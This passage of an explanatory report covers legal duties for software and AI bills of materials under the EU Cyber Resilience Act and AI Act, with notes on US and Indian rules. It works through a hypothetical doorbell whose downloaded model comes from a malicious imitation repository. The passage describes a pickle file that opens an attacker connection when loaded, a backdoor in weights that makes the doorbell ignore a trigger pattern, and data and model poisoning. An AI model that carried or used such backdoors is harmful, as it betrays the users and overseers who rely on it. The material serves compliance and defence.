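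Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, manufacturers don't have to publish their SBOMs. A customer, such as the owner of a doorbell, can't count on being able to search a product's SBOM for a malicious component. Manufacturers must keep their technical documentation for at least ten years and hand it to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for product rules, if the authority gives reasons for its request.

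The retailer's chatbot is probably outside the CRA as long as customers use it only through a website. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July guidance, explains that software that runs remotely is usually a service, not a product. The CRA could cover the chatbot if the retailer put it in a shopping app, because the law treats remote processing as part of a product when the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product needs it for one of its functions.

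The CRA also requires due diligence on other people's components, including free open-source ones. EUR-Lex lists four possible checks, which work poorly for a model from a public hub:

- The manufacturer can look for a CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. A model that a stranger shares for free will rarely have one.
- It can check whether the component gets regular security updates. Many models never get any, and a new upload may be the attack itself.
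- It can search vulnerability databases, which seldom list malicious models.
- It can carry out additional security tests, such as scanning the files and loading them on an isolated machine.

For most downloaded models, only the tests would give the manufacturer much information. Publishers of free models generally have no obligations to it under the CRA, so the manufacturer has to do the work itself.

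### Whether a model counts as a component

The CRA's definitions leave it unclear whether model weights belong in an SBOM. *The Cyber Resilience Act*, on cyberresilienceact.eu, defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic system, and software as the part of such a system that "consists of computer code". An SBOM covers the components in a product's software. If weights aren't code, a manufacturer could argue that they don't belong in the SBOM.

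The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) supports that argument. It describes computer code as either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code in a programming language. A safetensors file is neither, a pickle file is harder to classify, and a chat template or custom model code is plainly a program. On this reading, an SBOM could include a model's template but not its weights.

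The same draft also supports the opposite conclusion. It treats software as part of a product if the product needs it to perform its intended functions, and a doorbell that recognises people needs its model to do so. In *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*, the law firm CMS expects the required SBOM to "presumably" include a bill of materials for machine learning as well. This is a prediction from a firm that sells advice on complying with the CRA.

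The Commission could settle the matter, because the CRA lets it specify the format and elements of the SBOM. It has also said that later guidance may cover the overlap with the AI Act, but only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. In the meantime, a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, because leaving the weights out of the SBOM wouldn't excuse it from securing the product. Its risk assessment has to cover the whole product, and under the Commission's draft it can't pass the risk to users or suppliers.

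### A doorbell with a malicious model

Suppose a German company sells a video doorbell across the EU. The doorbell runs an image-recognition model that an engineer downloaded from a repository on a public hub. In January 2027, security researchers announce that the repository was a malicious imitation of a well-known one. The model's weights are in a pickle file that opens a connection to the attacker when a program loads it.

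The company must already report such attacks, even though the SBOM duty doesn't start until December. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirms that the reporting duty also covers products sold before the CRA fully applies. According to Lewis Silkin, another law firm, the duty continues even after the company stops supporting a product. For 15 months, a company may therefore have to file a detailed report about a product for which the CRA doesn't yet require an inventory.

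The company first has to decide what kind of event it is reporting. The CRA has two categories:

- An actively exploited vulnerability is a weakness for which there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it in somebody's system without permission.
- A severe incident is one that can seriously weaken a product's protection of important data or functions, or that "has led or is capable of leading to" malicious code in the product or on a user's systems.

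The doorbell most likely falls under the second heading, because the company has shipped malicious code and doesn't need proof that it ran in anyone's home. If the company found that the attacker had used the code to enter customers' doorbells, it would probably have an actively exploited vulnerability too. For flaws in third-party components, Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that a manufacturer must report exploitation only if it happened in the manufacturer's own product, so an attack on another company's cameras wouldn't be enough.

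The answer would be less clear if the weights were in a safetensors file and contained a backdoor, such as one that made the doorbell ignore anybody holding a certain pattern. There would be no malicious code in the usual sense. The company would have to ask whether the backdoor could undermine an important function, and for a security product it probably could. If the repository had harmed only the engineer's laptop, through a script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter, the company might still have to report, because an attacker who stole the update-signing key from that laptop could later send malware to every doorbell.

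### What to report, to whom and by when

The time limits start when the company becomes aware of the incident. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission considers a company aware once an initial assessment has established the incident with a reasonable degree of certainty. A researcher's email might not be enough until an engineer has confirmed that the model is in the doorbell. ENISA's reporting website doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware, so the company should keep its own record of who knew what and when.

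Suppose the engineer confirms it at 9:00 on Monday, January 11. The company then has three deadlines. The required facts below come from the August edition of ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which ENISA published before the website opened:

| Deadline | Report | Main facts required |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, January 12, 9:00 | Early warning | The manufacturer, the product, whether the company suspects a malicious act and, if known, the EU countries where the product is available |
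| Thursday, January 14, 9:00 | Incident notification | What happened, when it happened, when the company detected it, an initial assessment, and what the company and its users can do |
| One month after the notification | Final report | Severity, impact, the likely threat or root cause, and the measures in place |

An actively exploited vulnerability has the same 24-hour and 72-hour limits, but its final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. CMS mentions only the 14-day limit, so the doorbell company would get the wrong deadline for its final report on an incident if it relied on CMS.

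The company files all three reports through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, which opened on September 11, 2026. Each report goes simultaneously to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The company uses Germany's team because it makes its main cybersecurity decisions there. The German team passes the information to its counterparts in the other countries where the doorbell is sold. ENISA warns that if the company selects the wrong country's team, the report might be invalid and the company would have to submit it again.

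The company must also tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the incident and any steps they can take. If the company doesn't do so in time, the CSIRT may warn them itself.

From December 2027, the company will also have to report flaws in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. That rule works for an accidental flaw in an open-source library, but here the maintainer is the attacker. Reporting the model to the hub would be more useful, because it can remove the repository and warn others who downloaded the model.

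### What a code-only SBOM leaves out

Suppose the company has an accurate SBOM for every version of the doorbell's firmware, its built-in software, but the SBOMs list only code. They show PyTorch and its version but no model:

| Fact for the report | Does a code-only SBOM supply it? | Where the company could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Products and versions that contain the model | No; it narrows the search to versions with PyTorch | A record of the model file's hash for each version |
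| Countries where the doorbell is available | No | Sales records |
| Date when the malicious file entered the product | No | The model's revision and the download date |
| Whether the malicious code could run | Partly, from PyTorch's version | The file's format and the doorbell's loading settings |
| Root cause | No | The repository's full name, with its owner |
| Harm to customers | No | Device and network logs |

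The company can file the early warning without these facts, since it needs to name only a product it already knows about. The 72-hour notification is harder. Suppose the company has released 40 firmware versions across several products, all with PyTorch, and an engineer needs four hours to unpack one and identify its model. Checking them all would take 160 hours. Four engineers working ten hours a day could check 30 versions in three days, so the company would have to file with ten unchecked. If it had recorded a hash for each model file, it could find every exact copy with one search.

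If the company had fine-tuned a product's model, it would also need a record of the parent model. Without one, it might have to warn every customer, or warn too few and correct the mistake later.

A company with poor records may also never learn that it has a problem. If the engineer had left and nobody else knew where the model came from, the researchers' announcement would match nothing in the SBOMs. The company wouldn't become aware of the incident, so the 24 hours to report it wouldn't begin, and the attacker would keep access to the doorbells. The reporting duty works only for companies that know what they ship, which is a good reason to record models now rather than in December 2027.

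According to CMS, breaches of the CRA can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €25 million. Small companies can't be fined just for missing the 24-hour deadline, and reporting an incident doesn't by itself increase a company's liability.

Customers may also have claims. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The rules treat software as a product, so a doorbell company could have to pay for certain kinds of damage its software causes.

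### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control a safety function in a machine. A chatbot that answers questions about orders would not normally be high-risk.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them this year. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

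Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must prepare technical documentation under Article 11 and Annex IV. The documentation must explain how the provider used or modified any pretrained systems from other companies, and describe the training data, including where it came from and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the G7's list for AIBOMs overlaps with these requirements, so one set of records could serve both purposes. But Annex IV doesn't specifically ask for a model's revision or file hashes, so a provider could describe its base model over several pages without identifying the exact files.

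Article 15 covers the attacks that SBOMs miss. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components used in training). They don't have to prove that a model has no backdoor, which no current test could prove for a large language model. They can instead show that they checked where the model came from, scanned the files and limited what the system could do.

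If a high-risk system is also a product under the CRA, the manufacturer's CRA risk assessment must also consider data poisoning. A system that meets the CRA's security requirements counts as meeting the corresponding Article 15 requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

Separate rules apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2, 2025, these providers have had to document a model's design, training and testing for regulators, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

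These rules would help the retailer less than it might expect. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the training summary, but a summary needn't include hashes or a complete list of files. The retailer might learn that its base model was trained on a certain public dataset, but not whether it was the poisoned version.

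### The United States and India

The US federal government has relaxed its general rules for buying software. After Executive Order 14028, the White House budget office told agencies to have suppliers sign statements that they followed secure development practices, and provide SBOMs where appropriate. In January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, the office withdrew those instructions in memorandum M-26-05 and let each agency decide what to require based on risk. The executive order remained in effect. A supplier may therefore need an SBOM for one agency's contract and not for another's.

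Medical devices are the main exception. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires companies to provide an SBOM when they apply to sell a "cyber device", broadly one that contains software and can connect to the internet. The SBOM has to cover commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to accept an application with inadequate cybersecurity documents, so companies have a strong financial reason to get the SBOM right. The law doesn't mention model weights, so, as with the CRA, it is unclear whether the SBOM has to include them. An infusion pump's SBOM could list every package in detail without recording where a downloaded model came from.

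India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has gone further than the US in its written guidance. CISA refers to CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on Bill of Materials*, whose second version covers AIBOMs as well as inventories of software, hardware and cryptography. The guidelines are not a statute, so a supplier's exposure depends mainly on whether a regulator or customer requires the supplier to follow them. CERT-In also co-signed CISA's 2026 minimum elements.

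### Whether governments should require AIBOMs

Supporters of a legal duty argue that voluntary records will stay mostly empty. In the Alabama study, only 39% of AIBOMs listed any datasets. Package registries that required signatures achieved almost universal signing, which suggests that a requirement can work. For this reason, Friedman and Leiserson want governments to set a timetable.

A signature is much easier to enforce than an AIBOM, though. A registry can automatically reject a package without a valid signature, but no program can tell whether a description of training data is true. Critics of a mandate fear it would reward companies for filling in fields whether or not the entries were true, as the completeness scores in the Alabama study did. The FDA can at least examine an application before the device goes on sale. Under the CRA, manufacturers of most ordinary products assess their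 own compliance, so a poor AIBOM might go unnoticed until an attack.

Another objection is that SBOMs could reveal trade secrets, and this concern has already changed a US rule. The Commerce Department proposed requiring importers and makers of connected vehicles to file a software or hardware bill of materials with their annual declarations. According to Morgan Lewis, it dropped the requirement after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Importers and makers must instead certify that they have investigated their supply chains, and must keep supporting documents that the department can request. The CRA makes a similar compromise by letting manufacturers keep their SBOMs private.

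A broad mandate could be hardest on small developers. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and shares it for free may not know where the original training data came from and has no legal department to find out. If the law required documentation, they might stop publishing or copy another model's documentation. Legislators could exempt free models, as the AI Act largely does, but the doorbell company would then have to produce an AIBOM for a model whose publisher didn't have to give it any information.

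These objections apply much more strongly to training data than to the identity of a model. The doorbell company can record its model's repository, revision, file hashes and file format without anyone's help and without revealing a publisher's secrets. A regulator can check the record by extracting the model from a doorbell and computing its hash. If the law had required only those facts, and only from companies that sell products, the company would have known which doorbells were affected. The case for requiring dataset histories is weaker until regulators can check whether those histories are true.
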